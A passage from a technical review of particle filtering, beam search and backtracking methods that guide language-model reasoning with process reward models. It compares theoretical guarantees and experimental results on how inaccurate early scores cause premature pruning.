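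Giannone and colleagues list as a limitation that ePF's advantage is greatest with few paths and shrinks as their number grows, but the AIME accuracies show the opposite trend. They also report averages weighted toward large or small numbers of paths. In all eight settings, ePF's margin over the ordinary filter is larger in the average weighted toward large numbers, and in four of them ePF is behind in the average weighted toward small numbers. This makes sense, because with two paths there is little variety to protect.

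The results also depended on the length limit. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 and at most 4,000 tokens per solution, ePF scored 18.9 percent and the ordinary filter 20.0. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, ePF scored 38.9 percent, best-of-N 28.8 and the ordinary filter 26.6. The ordinary filter tended to settle on short answers, while ePF produced both short and much longer ones. Longer answers take more compute, so methods running the same number of paths can use different amounts of it. With 32 paths, ePF took an average of 272 seconds per AIME problem, the ordinary filter 198 and best-of-N 117.

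Tempering may not account for the whole gain. According to the pseudocode, ePF also uses systematic resampling, while the ordinary filter uses multinomial resampling. The condition that triggers tempering held in only 10 to 12 percent of steps on AIME 2025, and in the rest the two methods differed only in the resampling rule. Testing an ordinary filter with systematic resampling would have separated the two effects.

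Giannone and colleagues illustrate the method with a problem about a parabola and its image after a 60-degree rotation. The ordinary filter's solution stops after about 3,200 tokens without an answer, while ePF's reaches the correct answer, 62, after about 5,500. But ePF's solution is unsound, and a strict judge of steps should have rejected it. It equates the height of a point with the height of its rotated image, which happens to give the right height because of a symmetry the solution never mentions. It also places a point with a negative x-coordinate in the fourth quadrant.

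### Errors that tempering leaves in place

Giannone and colleagues acknowledge that their method can soften overconfidence but cannot fix a consistently inaccurate signal. The eight-path example shows another limit. ePF tempers scores only when they differ enough to push the ESS below a threshold. The misleading scores in the example differ only moderately, and their ESS of 7.5 out of 8 is far above the threshold, so ePF would not temper them at all.

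The trigger can work against a recovery. Suppose a program combined it with ratio weights, and a single surviving A path regained 59 percent of the weight after an accurate second score. The low ESS would set off the trigger, just as a collapse would. A tenth of the way through a run, the trigger would cut the path's share to 25 percent, leaving it about two copies instead of nearly five.

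## How accurate the scores and how many paths: what has been proved

Tempering and careful resampling limit the damage from bad scores, but they leave open how accurate the scores must be and how many paths a search needs. Three papers from 2026 prove partial answers. They measure score accuracy in different ways, and the sufficient number of paths ranges from one to hundreds of millions, depending on the assumptions. Below, H is the number of steps in a solution.

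### The sampling error of a particle filter

Golowich and colleagues analyse the filter that uses ratio weights and multinomial resampling at every step, then returns one path picked at random in proportion to weight. They measure its error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference, over all sets of solutions, between the probability that the filter's output falls in the set and the probability that the target distribution gives to the set. The error runs from 0 to 1. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target distribution gives probability only to correct solutions, so a filter with an error of 0.1 returns a correct answer at least 90 percent of the time.

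One of the two quantities in the bound is coverage, C, the largest factor by which a single step can raise the true value of a path. In the eight-path example, if the model takes route A a quarter of the time, the value before the first step is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.2. Choosing route A raises it to 0.5, a factor of 2.5. This factor also measures how far the model's sampling is from ideal, because a perfect sampler would take route A 62.5 percent of the time, 2.5 times as often as the model does.

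Along any correct path, these factors multiply to 1/m, where m is the model's overall chance of success. A model that succeeds once in 240 attempts at a 50-step problem could therefore have a coverage as low as 1.12, if every step contributes equally to the difficulty. If all the difficulty comes from one rare idea, the coverage is 240. The theory's results are therefore much more favorable for problems with many slightly risky steps than for problems that need one unlikely insight.

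The other quantity, D, is the chi-square divergence between the right proportions for unfinished paths and the proportions that the scores produce. Averaging over unfinished paths in their right proportions,

D = (average of score / value) × (average of value / score) − 1.

With the misleading scores of 0.4 for route A and 0.8 for route B, the averages are 3.5 and 0.83, so D is 1.9. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves D unchanged. Scores made by adding 0.4 to each true value keep the order but shrink the ratio, and they give a D of 0.27. D becomes very large when the scorer gives a valuable path a score near zero. If route A scored 0.01 and route B 0.8, D would be 93. D is therefore a reasonable measure of the errors that cause premature pruning.

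The theorem states that the filter's error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, and falls with the square root of the number of paths:

error ≤ H × √(C × (1 + D) / N).

With 50 steps, a coverage of 2 and a D of 1 at every step, the right side is 100/√N. An error of 0.1 therefore needs a million paths. With 32 paths, a common number in practice, the bound is 17.7, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. (The proof actually gives half the stated bound, which would cut a million to 250,000.)

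The proof follows the filter's estimate of Z, the model's overall chance of success. The estimate is right on average, but each round of resampling adds a random error of about √(C(1 + D)/N) relative to Z. The proof adds up these errors over the H steps as if none of them cancelled, which is probably one reason the bound is so loose. The usual way to account for cancellation is to track the variance of the estimate, but Golowich and colleagues give an example in which that variance grows like 2^(H/2) even though D never exceeds 2.

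The theorem also assumes that the score of a finished solution equals its true reward. This holds in a benchmark with an answer key, but most searches also use the PRM to make the final choice.

One very bad score can make D enormous even if the path it belongs to hardly matters. Golowich and colleagues therefore prove a second version that sets aside the paths whose share of the set is too small by a factor of M or more. The remaining paths contribute H × √(M × C / N) to the error. The paths set aside contribute their share of the target, summed over the steps. If the scorer gives a score of practically zero to 1 percent of the target's paths at each of 49 intermediate steps, this second term is 0.49, and adding paths does not reduce it.

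### A perfect scorer still needs several paths

If the scores equal the true values, D is 0, but the bound is still H × √(C/N), which is 0.1 for half a million paths. Golowich and colleagues show that part of this dependence on length is real. In their example, the model writes a string of H digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Writing a 1 instead of a 0 doubles the path's value, so each digit is a 1 with probability 2/3 in the target distribution.

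A filter with one path never reaches that proportion, since the path's weight is divided by itself and selection has no effect. With eight paths the proportion is 64.7 percent. The shortfall is about 0.15/N per digit and builds up over the string. Treating the number of 1s as roughly normal gives these errors:

| Digits | Error with 8 paths | Error with 32 paths |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
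| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

The number of paths must therefore grow at least in proportion to √H to keep the error from growing. With 50 digits, ten paths are enough for an error of 0.1, whereas the general upper bound is about 330,000. A real search probably needs a number between these, and no theorem narrows the range much.

The shortfall arises because paths compete for places within a small set. Golowich and colleagues remove it by replacing the weighted draw with rejection sampling. The program picks one of the current paths at random, extends it by one step and keeps the result with probability (new score) / (η × old score). It repeats this until it has kept N paths. η must be at least the largest factor by which one step can raise the score. In the digit example η is 4/3, so the program always keeps a 1 and keeps a 0 half the time. Each kept digit is then 1 with probability exactly 2/3,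 even with a single path.

The bound for this version is H × √(D/N), which is zero for a perfect scorer. The table shows how many paths the two bounds require for an error of 0.1 with 50 steps and a coverage of 2.

| D at every step | Ordinary filter | Filter with rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 505,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| 1.9 | 1,450,000 | 475,000 |

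Rejection sampling helps a great deal when the scores are nearly perfect, but only by a factor of three or four when they are as bad as the misleading ones. It also takes more computation per path, because the program generates about η steps for each one it keeps. If the PRM's score sometimes jumps from 0.02 to 0.9 in one step, η has to be 45.

Another modification reduces the bias by discarding whole runs. After each run, the program accepts the output with a probability proportional to the run's estimate of Z, and otherwise starts again. This works because a run that has lost its best routes tends to end with a low estimate. In the eight-path example with misleading first scores, runs in which only route B survives the first resampling have an average estimate of 0.09, while runs that keep two A paths average 0.28 and so are about three times as likely to be accepted. If every score is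 within a fixed factor of the true value, the error shrinks exponentially as N grows, rather than in proportion to 1/√N. The required N still grows with H and with the fourth power of the fixed factor.

### Filters that never look ahead

All these methods choose which paths to keep at one step without using scores from later steps. Golowich and colleagues call such methods myopic and prove that they all need more paths as solutions get longer, even if no score is wrong by more than a factor of e³, about 20, and the coverage is only 2.

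The proof uses scores that arrive late. Suppose each step chooses a digit, 0 or 1, one of which is slightly better, and the score shows which one only a step later. A single path has to choose every digit before it has any evidence, so it can only guess. Two paths can keep both options until the score arrives. To make two paths fail, the proof delays the score for one digit much longer and fills the steps in between with a copy of the problem on which a single path fails. If both paths have the same value for the delayed digit, that value is a guess. If they have different values, each value has only one path to get through the copy, and a single path fails there. Repeating this construction makes three paths fail, then four, and so on.

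The number of paths that provably fails is

log H / (4 × log log H),

with natural logarithms, for sufficiently large H. At 1,000 steps this comes to 0.89, which is less than one path. It reaches one path at about 5,500 steps and two at about 200 billion. The result therefore has no direct consequence for a search with eight paths and fifty steps. Its value is in the mechanism, since a PRM that recognises a bad choice only several steps later is quite realistic. Methods that look ahead or go back are outside the theorem.

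### Testing the theory by switching prompts

Checking these predictions requires a target distribution whose probabilities are known. Golowich and colleagues built one from a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and two prompts. The base distribution is what the model writes after one prompt, and the target is what it writes after the other. The true value of any beginning of a text is its probability under the target prompt divided by its probability under the base prompt, which can be computed exactly. To measure the sampling error, they compared the filter's output with text from the true target, using the average log-probability that the model assigns to each under both prompts.

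One experiment varied the coverage by pairing a base prompt that asked for a short story with 50 target prompts that asked for the same story in different styles. The filter used 32 paths, 32 tokens and exact scores. Its error was larger for styles further from the base prompt, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence per token.

A second experiment varied the accuracy of the scores and kept the base and target prompts identical. Each of fifty scorers favoured a particular style, such as that of a news article, and this distortion was strongest at the start and faded to zero by the last of 64 tokens. With identical prompts, sampling without selection would have been perfect, so all the measured error came from selecting on misleading early scores. The correlation between the distortion halfway through the text and the final error was 0.81.

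In a third experiment, with 2 to 128 paths, the error fell as the number of paths rose, and the filter came closer to the target than best-of-N did.

These results support the theory's qualitative predictions but not its quantitative ones. Golowich and colleagues substituted a Kullback–Leibler divergence in both experiments, because they could not compute the coverage in the first and the chi-square divergence was too erratic to estimate in the second. They also report chi-square values far larger than the number of paths, so the theorem gave no guarantee for runs in which the filter clearly helped. A distance based on average log-probabilities can also miss differences between two distributions with the same averages. The theory did not predict accuracy on mathematics problems, where the aim is one right answer rather than a faithful sample.

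### Bellman error

Zhu and Lu measure accuracy by how consistent the scores are from one step to the next. A path's true value equals the average of its values after one more step, over all the steps the model might write, as in the calculation that gave 0.2 for the bare problem. A PRM's scores usually break this rule. The Bellman error ε is the smallest number such that, for every possible beginning, the score and the average next score differ by at most a factor of 1 + ε. The misleading scores give a B path 0.8, but its scores after the next step are accurate and average 0.1. These differ by a factor of 8, so ε is at least 7.

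Small inconsistencies compound. If every score is 5 percent higher than the average of the next ones, the first of 20 scores can be more than two and a half times too high. Zhu and Lu prove that an ordinary filter reaches an error of δ if the number of paths is at least

L⁶ × H × (1 + ε)^(6(H − 1)) / (2δ),

where L is the largest factor by which a score can rise or fall in one step. For 20 steps the exponent is 114. The last column of the table uses L = 2 and δ = 0.1.

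| Bellman error | Factor (1 + ε)¹¹⁴ | Sufficient number of paths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 | 20,000 |
| 0.05 | 260 | 1.7 million |
| 0.1 | 52,000 | 335 million |

This compounding is why the threshold is 1/H. If ε is at most 1/H, the factor never exceeds e⁶, about 400, however long the solution is, and the total computation grows only with the square of the length. If ε stays at 0.05 while the length doubles from 20 to 40 steps, the factor rises from 260 to about 91,000. A scorer must therefore be more consistent for longer solutions, which is demanding.

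Zhu and Lu also prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. In the worst case, any method that can only sample next steps and read scores needs time at least proportional to (1 + ε)^(2H/3). Their proof uses a case where most of the target's probability is hidden among exponentially many solutions, so a sampler can find it only by trying beginnings one after another. But the exponent in the guarantee is nine times the one in this lower bound. At 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the lower bound's factor is 3.6 and the guarantee's is 52,000, so the theory barely narrows down the time needed at this length.

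Zhu and Lu prove that the error is at most 2Hε for a single path that draws each step in proportion to (probability under the model) × (score). With H = 20 steps, this limit is 0.4 at ε = 0.01 and reaches 1 at ε = 0.025. An upper limit above 1 is uninformative, so the theorem doesn't show, as they conclude, that the method is too weak to help much beyond that point. They correct the remaining error with Metropolis–Hastings steps, which accept or reject whole rewritten solutions.

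The path counts are hard to apply for two reasons. The factor L must bound falls as well as rises, so it becomes infinite if a wrong answer gets a reward of exactly 0. The theorem therefore covers graded rewards but not strict right-or-wrong marking. Even with graded rewards, the number of paths grows with the sixth power of L, so doubling L from 2 to 4 requires 64 times as many paths.

The Bellman error can also be large for a scorer that does no harm. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one step out of ten and never recovers, and a PRM judges perfectly whether all the steps so far are correct. A partial solution with no mistakes scores 1, and the average score after its next step is 0.9. The Bellman error is then 0.11 at every step, and over 20 steps the factor in the path count is about 165,000. Yet all correct partial solutions of the same length have the same true value, so at each length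 the PRM's scores are exactly proportional to the true values, and D is 0. The measure that Golowich and colleagues use is the better guide here. In the domino example, where the model sometimes repairs a slip, a perfect judge of steps would do badly on both measures.

### Beam search that ranks by estimated probability

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* studies the older form of beam search, which ranks unfinished texts by the language model's own probabilities and uses a reward model to score only the finished ones. The program estimates the probability of each next token by sampling N tokens and counting, so it doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities. Here the coverage coefficient C is 1 divided by the probability that the model writes the next token of the best answer. This matches Golowich and colleagues' definition of coverage when only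 one answer is correct.

The main negative result is that plain beam search can drop the best answer with probability at least one half when N, the number of samples for each path at each step, is at most C²/16. With C = 50, this bound is 156 samples. The best token would appear about three times among them, so the problem is not a failure to sample it.

In the proof's example, the best first token has probability 0.02, and an enormous number of other tokens share the rest evenly. Among 156 samples, the best token appears about 3 times and about 153 other tokens appear once each. The program estimates the probability of each of those as 1/156, though it is really close to zero. After the best first token, the same situation repeats, so the best path gets an estimated probability of about 3/156 × 3/156, or 1 in 2,700. After any other first token, the model always continues in one of two ways,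 each with probability one half, so those paths get about 1/156 × 1/2, or 1 in 312. They push the best path out of the beam, although their true probabilities are thousands of times smaller. As in the theorem of Joo and Klabjan, the search keeps the paths with the luckiest errors, but here the errors come from counting rare events.

The theorem requires the number of possible tokens to be much larger than C⁴, which is 6.25 million for C = 50 and far more than any real vocabulary. The proof mostly needs the rare samples not to repeat, and a vocabulary much larger than N² (about 24,000) is enough for that. The example therefore fits tokens only roughly, but it fits whole sentences better because a model almost never writes the same sentence twice.

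The remedy is to discard, before ranking, any token whose estimated probability is below a threshold slightly less than the true probability of the best token. This removes tokens that appeared once by luck. With this filter, the sufficient number of samples grows roughly in proportion to C instead of C². However, the constants are large. For answers of 10 tokens with C = 50, it takes about 53,000 samples per path and step to keep the filter from dropping the best token more than 5 percent of the time. At this length, the theorems prove an advantage over plain beam search only when C is above about 17,000, so the result is more about growth rates than practical savings.

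Nobody knows the probability of the best token in advance, so the practical version sets the threshold at 0.3 times the highest estimated probability at that point. In experiments with both versions on an artificial language model with 100 tokens, the filtered searches clearly beat plain beam search, best-of-N and majority voting when answers were 10 tokens long and each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success. The lead narrowed as the chance of success rose to 30 percent. With 40-token answers and a chance of about 0.8 per token, a complete attempt succeeded about once in 7,500 times. Best-of-N and voting then deteriorated quickly, while the beam searches continued to perform well.

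The guarantee depends on a condition called prefix competitiveness. At every length, the beginning of the best answer must be more probable than every other beginning, by a factor that grows with the length. Because this includes beginnings that differ only in the last token, each token of the best answer must be the model's most probable choice at that step. A model that always wrote its most probable token would therefore produce the best answer without any search. The theorems show how to avoid losing such an answer through sampling noise, and the artificial model in the experiments is built to give the best answer the same advantage.

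Without the condition, more sampling can make things worse. If the right token has probability 1/8 and a wrong one 7/8, a beam of one drops the right token at least three quarters of the time for any N, and almost always with a few dozen samples. A relaxed version of the theorem allows up to b − 1 more probable rivals at each length for a beam of width b. This is more realistic but still doesn't cover an unusual substitution that the model ranks below dozens of standard openings.

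The final choice adds an error of up to 2√(S × r), where S is 1 divided by the probability of the whole best answer and r is the reward model's average squared error. In the hardest experiment S was 100 and r was 0.01, so this term is 2, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 1. The improvement from exponential to polynomial growth therefore applies only to the search, not to the final choice. The paper also proves that filtered beam search cannot avoid the dependence on S in the worst case.

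### Which conditions a developer can check

| Result | What must hold | What a check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Golowich and colleagues | Low coverage and low D, the latter averaged over the target | Known answers and many continuations |
| Zhu and Lu | Small Bellman error and bounded jumps for every beginning | The language model and the PRM |
| Filtered beam search | The best answer leads at every length | One run that always takes the most probable token |

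Prefix competitiveness is the easiest condition to refute. If the model gets a problem wrong when it always takes its most probable token, the strict condition fails for that problem. Proving that the condition holds is harder because it concerns every possible prefix, but for hard problems this test will usually be enough.

Estimating the Bellman error also takes little compute. A developer takes an unfinished solution, has the model write perhaps 16 alternative next steps, scores them and compares the average with the current score. The developer needs a known answer only for the last step. However, the theorem uses the largest error over all partial solutions, and a sample gives only a lower bound on that. The estimate can also be large for a harmless scorer, such as the perfect judge of steps.

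Estimating D takes the most compute, but D corresponds most directly to premature pruning. Correct solutions written by the model are draws from the target distribution. A developer can cut each one after a given step, let the model finish it many times to estimate its value, and record the PRM's score. The averages of score/value and value/score then give D for that step, and comparing the values at consecutive cuts gives the typical coverage. This method fails on problems that the model never solves. It can also miss a rare path with a very low score, which might account for most of D.

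Estimates for each step would show where resampling is worth the risk. Suppose D is 100 at each of the first five of 50 steps and 1 afterwards, and the coverage is 2 throughout. Adding up the steps' contributions in the bound of Golowich and colleagues gives a requirement of about 2.6 million paths for an error of 0.1. If the filter skips resampling at the first five steps, their scores drop out of the calculation. The first six steps then act as one step with a coverage of at most 64, and the requirement falls to about 920,000 paths. Both numbers are too large to be practical, but the comparison supports waiting to resample until the scores become informative.

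## Looking ahead and going back

Waiting for informative scores uses extra compute because the program keeps extending bad paths in the meantime. The program can protect a path from an unreliable early score in two other ways, neither of which the lower bound of Golowich and colleagues covers. It can look ahead, generating or predicting later steps before it decides which paths to keep. It can also go back, either by rewriting text it has already accepted or by returning to a partial solution it passed over.

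### Scoring one step further

The classic look-ahead method is the auxiliary particle filter, which Pitt and Shephard published in 1999. A tracking filter of this kind waits for the next bearing before it chooses which guesses to copy, and then works in four steps:

1. For each guess, predict the target's next position and compute how probable the new bearing would be from there.
2. Resample in proportion to the old weight times that probability.
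3. Move each survivor forward at random, as usual.
4. Weight each survivor by the probability of the bearing from its actual new position, divided by the probability computed in step 1.

The division in step 4 prevents the filter from counting the same bearing twice. The equations of motion give the prediction with almost no computation. A language model has no such shortcut, so the program has to write a path's next step to find out what it is.

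Giannone and colleagues adapted the idea to language models as look-ahead modulation, an optional scoring step in their Entropic Particle Filtering (ePF). The model writes one further step for each path, the PRM scores it, and the program multiplies the path's resampling weight by that score. The program then deletes the extra steps and resamples the paths, and the model writes a new next step for each survivor. The main equations don't include a division like the one in step 4, so the look-ahead scores also shift the target distribution.

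In the eight-path example, the PRM initially scores the six route B paths above the two better route A paths, so the result depends heavily on the second score.

| Score of the look-ahead step | Route A's share of the weight | Chance of losing route A |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 14% | 0.29 |
| Accurate (A 0.5, B 0.1) | 45% | 0.008 |
| Misleading again (A 0.4, B 0.8) | 8% | 0.53 |

Look-ahead almost eliminates the risk if evidence in the next step leads the PRM to correct its score, but nearly doubles the risk if the PRM repeats the mistake. The PRM is quite likely to repeat it, because the misjudged substitution is still in the text. Under the ratio rule, the new score would replace the old one instead of multiplying it, so a repeated mistake would leave the risk at 0.29.

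Look-ahead runs only in the steps where ePF tempers the weights, so it adds at most 50 percent to the compute and usually much less. With 32 paths and Qwen2.5-1.5B, ePF with look-ahead took 304 seconds on average per AIME 2024 problem, compared with 272 seconds without it. In tests with Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 and 2025, look-ahead raised ePF's average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.2 points, with a mean gain of 1.5 points, or about half a problem per contest.

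Giannone and colleagues also compared the two versions at equal compute. They estimated that, in the worst case, eight paths with look-ahead use as much compute as twelve without it. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-1.5B with eight look-ahead paths came within 5 percent of its accuracy with 32 paths and no look-ahead. Qwen2.5-7B needed 16 look-ahead paths to do the same. The result for the smaller model probably overstates the compute saved, because the baseline used more paths than it needed. Elsewhere in the paper, ePF without look-ahead solved 6 of the 30 problems with that model using either 16 or 32 paths.

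### Changing what the model writes next

A program can also influence which step a path takes. The locally optimal proposal draws each next step with probability proportional to the step's probability under the model times the score of the text that includes it. In practice, the program samples M candidate steps for a path, scores them and picks one at random with probability proportional to its score. The path's weight is then the average score of the M candidates divided by the path's old score, so it no longer depends on which candidate the program picked. This takes M times as much generation, but it helps when viable steps are rare.

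The proposal still relies on the scorer. A single path choosing among the eight first steps in the example would take route A one time in seven. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that much smaller errors also add up. In its example, a model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, each equally likely, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. If the scorer is right except that it overrates any text ending in *a* by 5 percent, a single path guided by its scores writes *a* 51.2 percent of the time instead of 50. The total variation distance from the target distribution is about 0.19 after 400 letters and 0.67 after 6,400. Such errors do not build up if the scores are consistent, meaning that their Bellman error is zero.

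Developers can also train the look-ahead in advance. A twist function, a term from the statistical literature on particle filters, estimates the value of an unfinished text. For graded rewards, this value is the average final reward. Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained twist functions for language models and used them in sequential Monte Carlo. Zhu and Lu describe the training as raising the function's output on beginnings drawn from the target distribution and lowering it on beginnings that the current function favours, until the two sets match. Feng and colleagues (2024) applied the same framework to mathematics with their small value network.

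A twist function needs no extra generation during the search because it learns to look ahead during training. Unlike a general-purpose PRM, it can also be fitted to the model that will continue the text. However, training needs examples from the target distribution, and a model that rarely solves a kind of problem supplies few of them. Giannone and colleagues object that twist functions need careful tuning for each task and can still be overconfident early on. A twist function can anticipate late evidence of kinds common in its training data, but it may still lead the search to prune an approach it has never seen.

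None of this helps if the model almost never writes the right first step. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* proposes particle distillation for that case. The program runs the model twice for each token, once normally and once with a hint or a list of requirements in the prompt. It mixes the two sets of logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities. If a token that starts route A has probability 0.25 without the hint and 0.90 with it, an equal mix gives it 0.63. After the early steps, the program switches to resampling and favours paths on which the predictions with and without the hint agree.

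Particle distillation needs no PRM, but someone has to supply the hint. The paper reports gains of up to 26.5 percent on difficult clinical questions, using 8 paths instead of 32 independent answers. Graders score that benchmark using expert rubrics, and the method can use criteria from those rubrics as the hint. When it does, part of the gain comes from showing the model what the graders will look for.

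### Finishing paths before choosing

A rollout continues an unfinished path to its end. Enough rollouts and a way to check answers can replace the PRM's early score. *Sampling for Quality* proves that the weight with the lowest mean squared error for a path is the average final weight over all its continuations. Averaging over J sampled continuations instead adds an error proportional to 1/J.

A small J makes these estimates very noisy. Suppose the program finishes each of the eight paths twice after the first step. All four continuations of the route A paths fail in about 6 percent of runs, and the program then drops route A if any route B continuation succeeds. Even 6 percent is far below the 29 percent risk under the misleading scores.

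Each rollout is also a finished solution. At least one of these sixteen is correct with probability 0.98, so a program that can check answers should stop at the first success instead of using the rollouts to choose a path. Without a checker, the PRM has to score the finished rollouts. Late scores are usually more reliable than early ones, but a bias against a whole approach can last until the final line. Rollouts are most useful when the checker gives partial credit, or when a solution has many steps and most of the difficulty comes after the branch in question. They also take a lot of compute, which is why Monte Carlo tree search used so much more than best-of-N in the tests by Cinquin and colleagues.

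### Rewriting the surviving paths

Rejuvenation changes the copies made by resampling so that they differ again. The usual rule is Metropolis–Hastings, which proposes a change to a path and accepts or rejects it at random, with probabilities that leave the target distribution unchanged. In the simplest version, the program deletes the end of a path and the model generates a new one. If the target is (probability under the model) × (score), the model's probabilities cancel, so the program always accepts a new version with a higher score and accepts one with a lower score with probability (new score)/(old score).

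Rewriting earlier steps can bring back a lost route. Suppose resampling on the misleading first scores has left only route B, and the program tries to rewrite each of the eight first steps once. A new step takes route A a quarter of the time, and the program accepts a route A step with probability 0.4/0.8, or one half. Route A returns on at least one path in 66 percent of such runs. If the program waits for the accurate second score and rewrites both steps, it accepts every route A path, and the chance rises to 90 percent. But rewriting from the start takes more computation as the solution grows, and a path that settled on a wrong route fifteen steps ago can recover only by rewriting every step since then.

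*Sampling for Quality* combines rejuvenation with look-ahead. Its filter runs 16 paths and, for mathematics, extends them in blocks of 512 tokens. After resampling, the program tries twice to replace the latest block of each duplicate whose reward is below a threshold. Each attempt writes a new block, samples two continuations of both the old and new versions, and compares the versions' rewards and prospects. Even if each continuation is only one block long, the two attempts can take ten blocks per duplicate, or about 5,100 tokens, which is more than the experiments' 3,072-token limit for a complete solution.

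The method rewrites only the latest block, so it can replace a bad recent passage but cannot undo an earlier choice. It also doesn't preserve any one target distribution exactly, because the filter and the rewriting rule use different targets, and because the program rewrites only low-reward duplicates, which favours high rewards more than the rule allows. This matters little if the aim is to find one right answer.

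The table compares accuracy in percent with that of a filter that uses the same scorer but neither look-ahead nor rejuvenation.

| Model | MATH500, plain filter | MATH500, full method | HumanEval, plain filter | HumanEval, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.6 | 78.2 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 51.6 | 60.4 | 62.8 | 78.1 |

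The gains are large, but the comparison removes look-ahead and rejuvenation together, so it cannot show which of them helped. It also gives both methods the same number of paths, although the full method generates more text. The paper addresses the difference in text with a test on 82 problems from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Best-of-N and the plain filter levelled off at 73 percent, while the full method reached 94 percent at about 144,000 tokens per problem. However, best-of-N ranked its programs by the model's own probability, while the full method scored them with unit tests. Best-of-N would be a much stronger rival with the same tests, because it could return any program that passes. The mathematics results are better evidence on premature pruning, because the scorer there is a PRM.

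### Deleting one step at a time

Rohatgi and colleagues turn backtracking into a sampling method, which they call VGB. It extends a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum designed in 1989 for counting and sampling problems in computer science. A single path moves around the tree of all possible partial solutions. At each move, the program either adds a step or deletes the last one:

- Deleting the last step has a weight equal to the current score.
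- Adding a particular step has a weight equal to its probability under the model times the score of the resulting text.

The program draws one option in proportion to these weights. The total weight of adding a step is the average score one step later, so the chance of deleting is

(current score) / (current score + average next score).

The program goes back with probability one half if the scores are consistent, and is more likely than not to go back if the next steps turn out worse than the current score suggested. In the eight-path example with accurate second scores, it deletes a route B first step with probability 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and a route A first step with probability 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. Without backtracking, a single guided path takes route A 14 percent of the time. With backtracking, the first path to reach step two is on route A 45 percent of the time. If each route keeps its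 true score from then on, about 60 percent of the first finished ten-step solutions are on route A, close to the correct share of 62.5 percent.

The walk can also use delayed scores. In another example from the paper, each step is a 0 or a 1, every 1 multiplies the reward by about 2.7, and the score reflects each digit only one step later. A single path that only adds steps cannot use these scores, so it writes both digits equally often. The backtracking walk deletes a 0 with probability 0.65 and a 1 with probability 0.41.

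If every intermediate score is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value and the final reward is exact, the walk approaches the target distribution after a number of moves proportional to

H² × (1 + ε)⁴,

apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in a solution. The penalty for bad scores thus does not compound with length. It can still be large. The misleading scores overrate route B by a factor of 8, and 8⁴ is 4,096. The walk must also end on a finished solution, which may take about H attempts, so the total grows with H³. Rohatgi and colleagues note that a modified walk would reduce this to H². For 20 steps, H² is 400 moves before any constants, whereas writing one solution takes 20.

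The guarantee is much weaker if the scores are accurate only on average. The walk is then guaranteed only to give most solutions in the target at least a certain fraction of their correct probability. For 20 steps and near-perfect scores, that fraction is about 1 in 9,600 for 90 percent of the target. The proved number of moves also grows with H⁵. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a small absolute error in the scores is not enough for any efficient sampler. For example, a path with a true value of 0.001 can have a score of zero with an absolute error of only 0.001.

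The main experiments include no mathematics problems. In one, a small language model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter e. The score was zero for any text containing an e, and otherwise α raised to the number of tokens still to write. With α = 0.5, the program deletes the last token with probability 0.83 if only a tenth of the next-token probability is on tokens without an e, and with probability 0.36 if nine tenths is. It is therefore more likely to back out of phrases that are hard to continue. For a wide range of α, another language model judged its sentences more coherent than those of the standard method, which blocks forbidden tokens without ever going back.

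In a test on strings of matched brackets, the walk generated about as much text as two common methods that choose among blocks of candidates. None of the many settings of those methods beat it on both accuracy and variety. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits mostly require additional computation.

VGB can undo any earlier choice, including the first step, but slowly. Suppose a wrong step looks sound until ten steps later. The low scores there make VGB delete one step, but the steps before it still score well, so VGB moves forwards and backwards at random between the mistake and the point where the scores drop. It takes about 100 moves on average to get back to the mistake.

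### Accepting or rejecting whole solutions

Zhu and Lu avoid the slow return by writing a new solution from the beginning each time. Their sampler combines the locally optimal proposal with Metropolis–Hastings:

1. At each step, sample M candidates, score them and pick one by lottery.
2. Divide the average score of the M candidates by the score of the text before that step.
3. Multiply these ratios over all the steps of the solution.
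4. Replace the current solution with the new one if its product is higher. Otherwise, replace it with probability (new product)/(current product).

The product measures how far later scores fell short of earlier ones. In the eight-path example, a route B solution has a ratio of 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, at the second step, and a route A solution has 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. If later scores are consistent, the other ratios are close to 1. A new route A solution therefore always replaces a route B one, while a new route B solution replaces a route A one only a tenth of the time. The lottery still proposes route A one time in seven, but in the long run the current solution is on route A 62.5 percent of the time.

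The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 takes about three times as many rounds, whereas the guarantee for Zhu and Lu's ordinary filter requires 100 times as many paths. But each round takes a lot of computation. The proof uses a number of candidates per step that grows with the square of the solution's length, so a 20-step solution would need about 400 candidates per step, or 8,000 in total. It also assumes that the Bellman error is at most about 1/H. The main paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how few candidates would be enough in practice.

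Like VGB, this sampler can correct an early scoring mistake that later scores reveal, but it cannot correct a wrong final score, because that score is part of its target distribution.

### Returning to earlier branch points

A normal beam search or particle filter chooses its next paths only from the latest set. The method in *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) can instead extend any earlier partial solution again, without rewriting it. It stores the text and score of each one in a pool that grows by N entries per round.

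A search that always extends the top-scoring entries never goes back to the ones it passed over, because they rank below the entries it has already chosen. It always picks those same entries or their continuations next. Tran and colleagues propose two random rules that avoid this.

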